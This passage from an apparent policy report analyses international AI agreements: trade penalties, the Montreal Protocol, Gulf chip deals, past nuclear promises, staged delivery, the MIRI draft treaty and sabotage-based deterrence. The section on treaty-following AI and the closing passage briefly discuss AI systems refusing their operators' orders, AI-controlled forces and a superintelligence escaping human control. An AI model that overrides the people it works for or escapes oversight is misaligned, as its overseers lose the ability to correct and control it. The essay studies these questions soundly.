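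Trager and colleagues put more weight on penalties. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies, for having and enforcing adequate safety rules. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them chips. In the illustration, losing 3 in trade would reduce the value of staying out from 6 to 3 for the laggard. The laggard would then accept the same offer of 8 with only a 25 per cent chance that the leader would deliver.

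The idea comes partly from aviation. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how well governments oversee their airlines. If American regulators find that a country doesn't meet the agency's standards, they can stop its airlines from flying to the United States. A government that wants its airline to serve New York therefore has a strong reason to fix its rules, even though the UN agency can't punish it.

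To be certified, a country would have to enforce the trade restrictions itself. International sanctions often fail because each government hopes that another will bear the cost of imposing them. Under this plan, the penalties would already be in domestic law, and a government would have to act to avoid applying them. The weakness is that if one large market left, others could follow. Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 review that found treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. That is encouraging, though governments may choose trade penalties mainly for problems that were already easier to solve.

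AI is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is difficult to control and that export rules would have to develop further. The penalties would probably work better against AI services and chips than against products made with AI.

Under the plan, if a smaller country can't afford its own AI regulator, the organisation would monitor its companies for it, which would make joining cheaper. Leading AI states might get guaranteed seats on the board, as the most advanced nuclear states do at the IAEA, with other seats reserved for states further behind.

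Neither plan would require members to give up frontier AI. O'Keefe's members could develop it under common safety rules, and Trager and colleagues' plan would license developers instead of closing them down. Members would keep the chance of catching up, so they would give up less by joining than they would under a nonproliferation bargain. A leader that wanted them to give up that chance too would have to increase the rewards or the penalties.

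Penalties would also do little to change China's behavior. An import ban on Chinese goods would cost American companies a lot, and China could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports. Trade penalties are most useful against countries that need the leader's market much more than the leader needs theirs.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, combined payments, trade penalties and limits on the strongest countries. The best known of these chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries had to stop using CFCs by 1996, apart from a few exempt uses, while developing countries that used little per person had until 2010. Members also had to stop trading in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty.

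In 1990 the parties agreed to set up a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover the extra cost of switching to substitutes. The Multilateral Fund began work the following year with a three-year budget of $160 million. That budget could grow by up to half, or $80 million, if other countries joined, chiefly China and India, where demand for refrigerators was growing fast. Both had joined by the end of 1992.

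Recipients also help run the fund. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries, and a Multilateral Fund report lists Argentina as the committee's chair in 2024. An AI fund could copy this arrangement without giving anyone access to a model.

The sums are still modest. The Multilateral Fund's review of the year, *2025* (2025), lists 286 newly approved projects in 101 countries, plus one global project, at a total cost of $138.2 million, or about $1.4 million per country. About $58 million was for phasing out hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced CFCs but also damage the ozone layer, and $53 million was for reducing a later group of substitutes that warm the climate.

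The results have been very good. According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, developing countries have phased out CFCs and several other groups of chemicals, and should eliminate HCFCs by 2030. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) found the 147 developing countries ahead of their required HCFC cuts. The agency, a campaign group, still worried that these countries had produced more HCFCs than they used in every year since 2014, and criticised the fund for leaving money unspent. According to IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), the ozone layer is expected to recover by 2066.

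The treaty cost little partly because no country expected to gain global dominance by keeping CFCs. In the terms of the illustration, *W* was small. Developing countries mainly wanted affordable refrigerators, and the fund paid for a way to make them without CFCs. Rich countries also had a strong health reason to pay. IGSD, an environmental institute, credits the treaty with preventing hundreds of millions of cases of skin cancer and cataracts in the United States alone.

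The Montreal Protocol is a much better guide to an AI bargain with Egypt than to one with China. A state far behind the AI frontier that wants AI for schools and clinics is in a similar position to a country that wanted refrigerators under the protocol. A leading state could pay for a safer way to get the same benefit, give the other state more time to meet safety rules, and restrict trade with it if it stayed out of the agreement. A country that wants frontier AI for its armed forces, or hopes to lead the world in AI, has no comparable substitute.

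The Montreal Protocol also differs from the NPT in what the strongest countries gave up. They accepted the earlier deadlines and closed their own CFC factories first, so poorer countries could see the limits working before their own took effect. If the United States asked other countries to limit AI while continuing its own development as before, they would have to trust it without this evidence.

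### Competing suppliers

A leader's offer also has to beat whatever a rival is offering. Suppose another country would supply the laggard with AI worth 3, but only if it stayed out of the leader's agreement. That would raise the value of the laggard's alternative in the original illustration from 6 to 9. An offer of 8 would be enough only if the laggard trusted the leader completely. If the laggard saw a 62.5 per cent chance that the leader would deliver, the leader would have to raise its offer to 12.8.

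The Gulf states show how much a well-placed country can get. CNAS's *A Fight Among China Hawks Could Imperil U.S. AI Dominance* (2024) describes the Biden administration as deeply divided over chip exports and Microsoft's $1.5 billion deal with G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. G42 had already said it would phase out Chinese hardware. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped the Emirates' imports of advanced chips.

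In May 2025, two days after the Trump administration dropped that rule, the American and Emirati governments presented plans for a five-gigawatt group of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi. In November the United States authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

The announced terms did not require either country to give up frontier AI. Dennis and colleagues had already listed the Emirates among the countries whose companies were trying to build it. The United States was therefore supplying chips, the most useful input for reaching the frontier, in return for investment, business for its companies and Emirati distance from China. This may be sensible foreign policy, but it makes a nonproliferation bargain harder to reach. A Gulf government that can buy chips while keeping its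 own AI programme will want a great deal more in exchange for closing that programme.

Poorer countries have received less. Dennis and colleagues report that the American Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI pledged $100 million for training and access in developing countries, which is less than the ozone fund approved in 2025 alone. Private investment can be larger, as when Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya, including a laboratory for local developers. But companies invest where they expect customers, so the countries with the least to offer may still be left out.

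China has been courting many of the same governments. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 made "shared benefits" one of its principles. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai, and offered to share Chinese experience and products with developing countries. Three days earlier, President Trump had ordered a programme to export packages of American chips, models and applications. The contest over Egypt's data centres suggests that such competition can get individual countries better offers.

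O'Keefe expected his coalition to compete with Chinese aid that came with fewer conditions. A government may prefer a somewhat worse Chinese model to an American one that requires inspections and a promise never to build its own. Competition may also make a government more willing to depend on a foreign service, because being cut off does less harm if it can turn to another supplier.

China can match American offers of models much more easily than offers of chips, because it publishes strong open-weight models but has little advanced hardware to spare. This gives the United States a reason to compete with chips and data centres, which could do the most to help a recipient reach the frontier. Nuclear exporters had a similar problem in the 1970s and dealt with it by agreeing on common export conditions. The United States and China have no such agreement for AI, so a laggard that dislikes one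 country's conditions can ask the other for a better deal.

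## Whether laggards could rely on the leader's promises

In a nonproliferation bargain, the laggard gives up its chance of catching up immediately, while the leader pays over many years. As in Stafford and Trager's payment deals, the laggard's threat to restart its programme weakens as the leader pulls further ahead. The leader will then keep paying only if stopping would also hurt it enough through lost trade, a damaged reputation or retaliation.

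Suppose, with invented numbers, that paying the laggard costs the leader 3 a year. Avoiding a restart of the laggard's programme is worth 10 to the leader in the first year, and that value halves every year. If the leader would also lose 4 in trade and reputation by stopping, it keeps paying indefinitely. If it would lose only 1, the total benefit of paying falls to 2.25 in the fourth year, which is less than the payment, and the leader stops. A laggard that foresees this may never sign. In the long run, it can rely on the leader's promise only if breaking it would hurt the leader in ways that have little to do with the laggard's AI programme.

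### What AI would have to change

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine a promise that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They identify two difficulties with relying on such a promise. The "power shift" problem is that the penalty for breaking a promise may seem trivial to a country once AI has made it far richer and stronger, even if that penalty looks large today. The "type shift" problem is that a government's intentions can change, because new people take office or the current leaders want more once they can get it.

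The power shift would be this severe only if AI had extreme effects. The leader's advantage would have to keep growing, so that no laggard could catch up later. To stop fearing retaliation, the leader would have to be able to find or block nearly all of a nuclear-armed rival's weapons. It would also have to stop needing other countries' customers and goods, including Chinese rare earths and Taiwanese chips. Patell and Guest think it is "not at all clear" that such a decisive advantage is possible. If the advantage were temporary, the laggard would need to rely on the leader's promises only until it caught up.

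These conditions are much harder to meet for China than for Egypt. The United States could already defeat Egypt without advanced AI, so AI changes little militarily between them. Egypt's worry is economic and diplomatic. It fears that a far richer United States would no longer care about Egyptian support or about what others think of American conduct.

The type shift problem requires none of this, since an election is enough.

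### Four earlier promises

| Case | What the weaker side was to give up | What the stronger side offered | Legal form | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The Soviet Union's freedom to build a bomb | Disposal of American bombs once controls were working | A proposal that nobody signed | Soviet nuclear test in 1949 |
| Budapest Memorandum, 1994 | Soviet nuclear weapons on Ukrainian territory | Respect for Ukraine's borders; no force or economic coercion | A memorandum, in force on signature | Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded in 2022 |
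| Libya, 2003 | Nuclear and chemical weapons programmes | An end to sanctions and isolation | Public statements after secret talks | Sanctions ended; NATO air strikes in 2011 helped rebels overthrow the government |
| Iran, 2015 | Most of its enriched uranium and much of its enrichment capacity | Relief from sanctions | A political agreement, endorsed by the UN Security Council | The United States left in 2018 and bombed nuclear sites in 2025 |

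Russia broke its promises to Ukraine, and the United States abandoned its promise to Iran. Much of the other bitterness over these cases is about promises that nobody made.

Ukraine asked for guarantees but got "assurances". According to Euromaidan Press (2014), guarantees would have been "an alliance-type commitment none of the guarantors was prepared to undertake". Under the assurances listed in the Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Budapest Memorandum*, Russia, the United States and Britain would respect Ukraine's borders, refrain from force and economic coercion, go to the United Nations if someone attacked Ukraine, and consult one another. Russia has a veto in the Security Council, and neither the United States nor Britain had promised to send troops. The UN's copy of the *Budapest Memorandum* (1994) shows that Ukraine registered it only on 2 October 2014, after Russia had taken Crimea.

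Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up Soviet nuclear weapons in return for nearly the same assurances as Ukraine, but of the three, Russia has invaded only Ukraine. The wording of the assurances therefore probably mattered less than what Moscow wanted.

Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, renounced his weapons programmes in December 2003. The United States and Britain largely delivered what they had offered, and by 2006 Washington had restored full diplomatic relations. In 2011 NATO bombed his forces under a UN mandate to protect civilians, and rebels killed him that October. Nobody had promised to keep him in power, but other governments noticed what happened to him. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea called Libya's disarmament a trick to leave the country defenceless.

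The Iran agreement is the clearest example of the risk in relying on American promises. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and intrusive inspections, and the other parties lifted sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began exceeding them a year later.

The agreement did have an automatic penalty. As Patell and Guest explain, any participant could report a serious breach to the Security Council, and UN sanctions would then return unless the council voted to continue the relief, which any permanent member could block. This "snapback" protected the great powers against Iranian cheating, but Iran had nothing comparable to use when the United States left and could only resume its nuclear work. The agreement also included no promise not to attack, and Israel and the United States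 bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The European parties used the snapback a few months later.

America was not much stronger relative to Iran in 2018 than in 2015, but it had a different president. Russia also had a different president by 2014 from the one who signed its promises to Ukraine, and its intentions had changed. A change in the stronger state's intentions (type shift) therefore explains the broken promises better than a change in relative power (power shift). A laggard should worry about the leader's next government even if AI never gives the leader a decisive advantage.

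### Delivery in stages

If each side delivers a little at a time, neither has to trust the other with everything at once. But a schedule can favour the side that writes it, as the Baruch Plan shows. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), a speech to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission, the financier and US representative Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the parties had agreed on a system of control and put it "into effective operation". The earlier Acheson-Lilienthal Report, on which Baruch built, had the same order. In the extract published by the Nuclear Museum, the report's plan does not require the United States to stop making bombs even when the new system begins work.

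The first step in Baruch's schedule was a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources. Americans would have learned Soviet secrets before giving up anything comparable, and could then have abandoned the process with little loss. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, made the same complaint at the time. He said the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue.

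The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months. OSTI's *International Control* reports that he wanted to consider how to check compliance only after the ban took effect. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The American arsenal grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, the year of the first Soviet test.

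Better staging would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think that Stalin was determined to have a bomb, that many American officials did not want to give theirs up, and that no inspection system could have satisfied both sides. But their general point also applies to AI. Every stage helps one side more than the other, and the two sides may disagree about how much.

A fairer schedule would let the laggard resume its programme from roughly the same relative position if the leader stopped delivering what it had promised. The leader might supply chips before the laggard closed its largest training site, and the laggard might reveal the location of its data centres only as American ones opened to inspection.

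The last stage remains a problem because a laggard that has dismantled everything has nothing left to withhold. One answer is to let the laggard keep the modest programme that Stafford and Trager thought a leader might tolerate.

### Chips held abroad and shared keys

A leader could also leave something valuable in the laggard's possession. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States house many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over, and use them remotely to train and run models. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. They could stay abroad indefinitely because the United States could keep using them, whereas money in escrow must eventually be returned to its owner, who could then break the promise without losing it.

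In 1946, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report similarly proposed spreading the international authority's nuclear plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would be defenceless if the system collapsed. Baruch kept the wide distribution but saw the danger in it. He estimated that another country would need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but only 12 months if it seized one of the plants.

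Chips have the same drawback, since a laggard that seized a large data centre could use it to train the models it had promised not to build. A third country with no frontier programme could host the chips instead, but the laggard would then need to trust that country too. The chips would also lose value within a few years unless the leader kept adding newer ones. Patell and Guest warn that a leader with powerful enough AI might take its chips back by force, though it would have to strike the laggard and the host at the same time.

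Setting the size of the deposit is also hard. If the United States kept a tenth of its computing power abroad, losing it would hurt today, but perhaps not if the other nine-tenths were about to produce a decisive advantage. The deposit would have to grow with the stakes, and American voters would probably object well before it was large enough.

Shared control addresses the commitment problem more directly than any other remedy. Finke mentions switches that would let one signatory halt another's AI development. Each party would hold a key to the other's systems, so the leader could not start a training run above an agreed size without the laggard's approval. The laggard would keep its leverage even as the gap grew, because the leader would need its consent for every such run.

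The leader would fear extortion, since a laggard could refuse its key until it got better terms on trade or territory. The agreement could limit refusals to cases where a neutral body had confirmed a missed delivery, though both sides would fight over who sat on that body. The keys would control only chips built with the necessary locks and would not affect models the leader had already trained. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that flexible controls built into AI hardware could still take several years to develop. A leader that accepted such keys would no longer be free to train whatever it liked, so the agreement would become partly one of mutual restraint.

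### Notice and expiry

A withdrawal clause lets a leader leave an agreement legally, so its terms matter to a laggard as much as the payments do. Finke recommends four months' notice, which matches the fastest time in which a frontier data centre has been built so far, so that members could respond in time to an outsider catching up. A gigawatt-scale site would probably take longer, since the fastest plan for one allows 12 months.

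Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements that Finke cites. If no outsider could realistically reach the frontier, he would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because of the disputes over how North Korea left the NPT and America left the ABM Treaty.

Finke's clause protects members against an outsider but does little for a laggard that fears the leader will withdraw. After five years without frontier work, a laggard would need far more than four months to rebuild its teams and data centres. Unequal notice periods would protect it better, for instance two years for the leader and four months for the laggard. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a member cannot complete its withdrawal while it is fighting a war. An AI agreement could likewise stop a leader from withdrawing while it still owed deliveries.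 No court could enforce such a clause, but it would make a breach plain to everyone.

Expiry dates can help too. Finke proposes a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out when it was safe to relax the limits. If the parties could not agree on the organisation's conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Each renewal would give a laggard a chance to refuse, the leverage that the non-nuclear states gave up in 1995.

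That leverage helps the laggard only if it is still strong when the date arrives. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) warns that a party that has grown more powerful will get better terms at renegotiation, and that both sides might race to improve their position beforehand. Fixed-term agreements therefore suit a bargain in which the leader shares technology and the gap stays about the same. If the leader only pays money, the laggard would be weaker at each renewal.

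### AI systems that obey treaties

If type shift is the main danger, a leader might try to bind its successors by building its promises into its AI systems. AI developers already write specifications of how their models should behave. Patell and Guest suggest that these include respect for other countries' sovereignty, so that a model would refuse to help plan an attack on another country. A similar rule might make the AI system that runs a leader's online service refuse an order to cut off a laggard that had kept its side of the bargain.

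Current training methods sometimes fail to make models follow their specifications, and anyone who holds the weights can easily undo such training. A laggard would have to check that the leader's known systems contained the rule and that the leader had no secret systems without it. It would also have to worry about the next generation of models, since models now help build their successors. Even a model that always followed the rule might invent a weapon that soldiers could later use without the model's help.

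A rule that no future government could remove would also be dangerous. Developers need to be able to correct faults they discover in AI systems, and methods for making a good rule permanent could lock in a bad one just as firmly. For now, a written specification is useful mainly as evidence of what the leader intends, so a laggard would be unwise to give up its programme in return for one.

### How the United States could show restraint

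Patell and Guest assume that a rival might attack the United States before the United States gained a decisive advantage, and ask what could reassure that rival. In their model, if the rival would lose 30 units by attacking early and 100 from a later American attack on its survival, it strikes first when it sees more than a 30 per cent chance of that later attack.

Suppose the rival is certain that America will get a decisive advantage and, seeing a 50 per cent chance that America would use it, attacks. If the rival instead sees only a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 60 per cent chance that America would get it in that case, the overall danger falls to 15 per cent, given the same chance of use, and the rival waits. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how modest reassurance may be enough when the rival is unsure whether the danger exists. This is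 why Patell and Guest are more hopeful about the real world than about the hardest version of the problem.

They compare several ways of making a promise costly or impossible to break.

| Signal | How it works | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Spend resources now, whatever happens later | Poor, since an aggressive state would pay too |
| Instalment costs | Commit to spending resources later, whatever happens | Poor, for the same reason |
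| Tying hands | Make a public promise that would damage the country's reputation if broken | Some value, but probably too weak by itself |
| Reducible costs | Put up assets that the country recovers or keeps by behaving well | Among the more promising, if large enough |
| Foreclosure guarantees | Make the attack impossible | Complete reassurance if it worked, but technically very hard |

Their case against sunk costs is persuasive. An aggressive government has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack, because it plans to exploit its advantage later, so it would accept any sunk cost that a peaceful government would. A penalty works only if it falls on the government that breaks the promise and is at least as large as what that government would gain. If an aggressive America expected to gain 100 from breaking its promise and lose 20 in reputation, it would need to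 have another 80 at risk. The loss in reputation might be smaller than 20, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

Patell and Guest also list steps that Washington could take soon. It could hold regular talks with rivals, appoint officials with a record of restraint, limit secrecy around AI weapons programmes and require more congressional oversight of first strikes and covert action. They think several of these steps together might reassure a rival, although none would alone. Congress has been a weak check so far. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes on Libya were not "hostilities" under the law that limits military action without congressional approval to 60 days. New rules for AI weapons could also backfire by giving the impression that such weapons were close.

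Two of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas would build the restraint into machines. "Active shields" are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack, and "automatic degradation" would lock or destroy important American assets if the United States struck first. Both sides would have reason to try to deceive the sensors these devices rely on. A simpler lock, such as one that disables a missile over a rival's territory, would be harder to fool because it needs only the missile's location. Patell and Guest consider it very unlikely that the United States would accept such devices today.

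A strategy of restraint fits China much better than Egypt, because Washington has a reason to reassure a country that might otherwise attack it, and most laggards lack the means to attack. In a nonproliferation bargain, a laggard also wants to know both that the leader won't attack it and that the chips and models will keep arriving. A promise to respect its sovereignty covers only the first.

### Signing before anyone knows who will win

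A leader may be more willing to make binding promises while it still fears losing. Forethought, a research organisation, gives an example in which the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources. Without a deal, each has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage and ending up with 10,000 units, leaving the other with 1. Forethought assumes that both value every tenfold increase equally, so going from 1 to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The gamble is then worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units, whereas an agreement to share equally would give each 5,000.

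Both sides would rather split equally than gamble on winning, as long as neither has more than about a 92 per cent chance of winning. If the United States had a 95 per cent chance, it would want at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units, while China would prefer anything above 1.6 units to the gamble. So some deal is always possible, but it may not be fair, and a laggard that waits can expect a worse offer.

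These results depend on how governments value very large gains. If the United States valued 10,000 units exactly twice as much as 5,000, the even gamble would be worth 5,000.5 to it, and it would have no reason to share. How the winner values large gains also affects whether it would later keep its word. On Forethought's scale, doubling from 5,000 to 10,000 is a small gain compared with the loss from falling to 1, so the winner would keep the agreement if breaking it carried more than about a 7.5 per cent risk of that loss. A government that valued every extra unit equally would be much harder to deter.

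Forethought itself expects a party that is confident of winning to have a strong reason to defect. It mainly proposes that the two powers grow in proportion, so that each can see what the other is doing and punish small violations before they add up. This works only if no single violation is decisive. The key technologies may also be easy to build up in secret. Its other suggestions include AI systems that punish their own side for breaking the deal, and an armed force that both countries build and AI systems control. Forethought is "more hopeful than not" about enforcement, which seems optimistic given how little of this exists.

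Another argument for early deals is that two powers sharing the gains from AI would leave more room for different values than one power that took everything, and each could learn from the other's mistakes.

One objection is that governments would be making huge and possibly permanent decisions before they understood them. Forethought compares this to Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. A poor country that gave up frontier AI today in exchange for cheap online access might be making the same mistake. Forethought suggests safeguards such as expiry dates, limits on how much anyone can sign away, and a right to cancel deals that were clearly unwise when the parties made them.

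A laggard would be wise to insist on these safeguards, though each also makes the leader's side of the deal less secure. The laggard also can't wait long, because its bargaining position is best while the winner is uncertain. Shared keys and reliable treaty-following AI may be years away, so an early agreement would have to rely on staged deliveries, chips held abroad and long notice from the leader.

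## Agreements that bind the United States and China and close the frontier to others

The United States and China could also combine the two kinds of agreement by limiting their own AI development and jointly keeping every other country from reaching the frontier. The limits on their own development would be mutual restraint. Keeping other countries out would be a nonproliferation bargain if the two powers gave those countries something in return, and denial if they didn't.

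The limits on the United States and China and the limits on everyone else reinforce each other. If only the two powers stopped, someone else would eventually catch up. As long as the two competed for customers, neither could close the frontier to others.

### Why the superpowers kept others out together

The closest precedent is cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons. Scholars have described the nuclear regime as a cartel, in which the strong coerce the weak, or as a grand bargain, in which the weak comply willingly because they get something in return. Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that it had to be both. Some states would give up the bomb only under pressure from both superpowers, but applying that pressure was feasible only if most states complied voluntarily.

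Some invented numbers show why. Forty countries could build a bomb, and stopping all of them is worth 60 a year to the superpowers. Coercing one country costs 3 a year, so coercing all forty would cost 120, twice what stopping them is worth. But 35 of them will forgo the bomb in return for benefits worth 1 each. The other five would build it if offered only benefits, so they have to be coerced. The superpowers then pay 35 for benefits and 15 for coercion, a total of 50, which makes the regime worth having.

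The superpowers also had to act together, because a country under pressure from one of them could otherwise have turned to the other for protection or technology. Coe and Vaynman argue that they were willing to cooperate because the early spread of nuclear weapons had disrupted politics inside their own alliances. France first tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's integrated military command in 1966. The Soviet Union helped China's weapons programme until 1959, and by 1964 it had a hostile nuclear power on its border. An ally with its own bomb needs its protector less and is harder to control, so each superpower had reason to keep nuclear weapons from its allies as well as its enemies.

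Each superpower therefore put much of its effort into restraining its own side. The United States gave up the Multilateral Force, pressed West Germany to sign the NPT, and in 1976 got South Korea to cancel its purchase of a French reprocessing plant. The Soviet Union kept its Eastern European allies from building weapons. The two also sometimes helped each other directly. In 1977 Soviet officials told Washington that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, and Western pressure helped stop the test.

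Coe and Vaynman find support for their theory in data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the NPT or broke its rules. They conclude that the regime reduced proliferation substantially, which earlier researchers had doubted. If they are right, joint pressure from the superpowers caused much of that reduction, and an AI treaty that copied the NPT's text without an understanding between the United States and China would achieve little.

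The nuclear precedent is less encouraging about restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons while their own combined arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s. The United States and China could likewise agree to close the AI frontier to others and keep racing each other.

The United States and China would also have different tasks. Many of the countries best placed to follow the leaders, such as Japan, South Korea, the Gulf states and the larger European ones, are American allies or partners, so the United States would have to restrain them. China has few allies with significant AI developers, so its main task would be at home, stopping its companies from publishing the weights of their best models. Neither power has yet had a shock like those France and China gave the superpowers, because no ally of either has used frontier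 AI to act independently.

### The MIRI draft

The most detailed plan for the combined form is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Aaron Scher and three colleagues published it in November 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose leaders expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Scher and his colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers can show that it is safe, which they think could take decades.

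Scher and colleagues argue for including all countries mainly because of timing. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China also paused but nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. An agreement between the two powers meant to last decades would therefore fail unless it also stopped other countries from catching up.

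The draft would prohibit anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The limit is very low. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic used 33 times the limit to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was far behind the frontier by late 2026. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the limit. Developers in both countries would have to stop frontier training.

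To enforce this, governments would have to know where the chips are. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. This cap fits the training limits fairly well, because 16 H100s, each performing about a thousand trillion useful operations per second, would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

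But 1,600 such chips would need only a week. They would cost roughly $50 million at the same price and amount to about 0.25% of the chips that Epoch believes smugglers brought into China through 2025. Scher and colleagues therefore don't think it is enough to track new chips as they leave the factory. They want intelligence agencies and police to find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

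Scher and colleagues expect each power to suspect the other of hiding chips, so their plan relies heavily on what each can verify for itself. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored data centres, because devices that could check a chip's use from a distance are still immature. Coe and Vaynman's later work suggests that states will resist this kind of inspection. Scher and colleagues admit that such inspections could leak sensitive information, but they consider a race to superintelligence far more dangerous.

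The draft's most unusual part is its ban on research towards superintelligence. If better methods kept cutting the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year, as they have in the past, a training run within the legal limit could produce a model as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet a little over three years after that model's release. Inspectors would also have to look for ever smaller groups of chips. Some advances come suddenly and could make a safe limit unsafe with almost no warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing power by a factor of about seven.

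The ban would let developers build narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the prohibited work. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and use ordinary intelligence gathering. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. These measures might work for large laboratories, but it is hard to see how they could catch a few capable people working privately with a good idea and 16 chips.

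Countries that stayed outside the agreement would face export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions. If one of them still worked towards superintelligence, members could "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project by other means. Countries that joined could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The main plan doesn't specify how much of either, because Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly every country.

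| Clause | Whom it binds | Restraint or nonproliferation |
|---|---|---|
| No training above 10²⁴ operations | Every member, including the two powers | Restraint |
| Approval for runs above 10²² | Every member | Restraint, though mild |
| No more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | Every member | Verification of the restraint |
| Ban on research towards superintelligence | Every member | Restraint |
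| Continued use of existing models | Nobody; it benefits those who have them | Nonproliferation in effect |
| Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | Mainly states outside | Nonproliferation, by denial |
| Security and access to AI infrastructure | The providers | Payment for nonproliferation |
| Sanctions and disruption | Anyone who builds towards superintelligence | Enforces both |

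Most of these clauses impose mutual restraint, and the draft is much fairer than the NPT because all members have the same limit. But the United States and China could keep using the models they had already trained, as long as these were considered safe, while a country without such a model could not train an equal one for as long as the agreement lasted. The date the limit took effect would work rather like the NPT's cutoff of 1 January 1967, separating countries that had the technology in time from those that didn't.

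The two powers would also govern the agreement through an Executive Council, as its first members. They could later admit other countries with great power or particular influence over AI development.

### Sabotage in place of a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) keep nonproliferation towards the rest of the world but replace restraint between the powers with the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it saw that the rival was close to dominating the world through AI. It might begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and end by bombing data centres. Because each power knows this, neither can safely try for dominance. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's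 mutual assured destruction.

They propose something closer to the nuclear nonproliferation regime for dealing with other states and terrorists. Governments would track AI chips much as they track fissile material, protect model weights from theft and require safeguards on models the public can use.

This strategy is attractive because neither power has to trust the other's promises. But each has to know how far the other has progressed, and a better algorithm running in an ordinary data centre might go unnoticed until it was too late. AI also improves in many small steps, and it is unclear which of them would justify an attack. The MIRI draft would also let members resort to disruption, but everyone would know in advance that a training run above 10²⁴ operations was a violation.

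The threat of sabotage also works only while data centres remain easy to attack. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty preserved a similar vulnerability. Without a treaty, either power could bury its data centres or spread training across many small ones. The United States, with about seven times as much computing power as China, would also have more to lose from sabotage, so China could slow the Americans down without agreeing to any limit on itself.

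Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's strategy is therefore more plausible as a description of what happens without an agreement than as a stable substitute for one. It could still help produce an agreement if both governments preferred accepting inspectors to waiting to be attacked.

Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a November 2026 essay that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Sabotage between rivals would help with that danger only if it happened before the system escaped.

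### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

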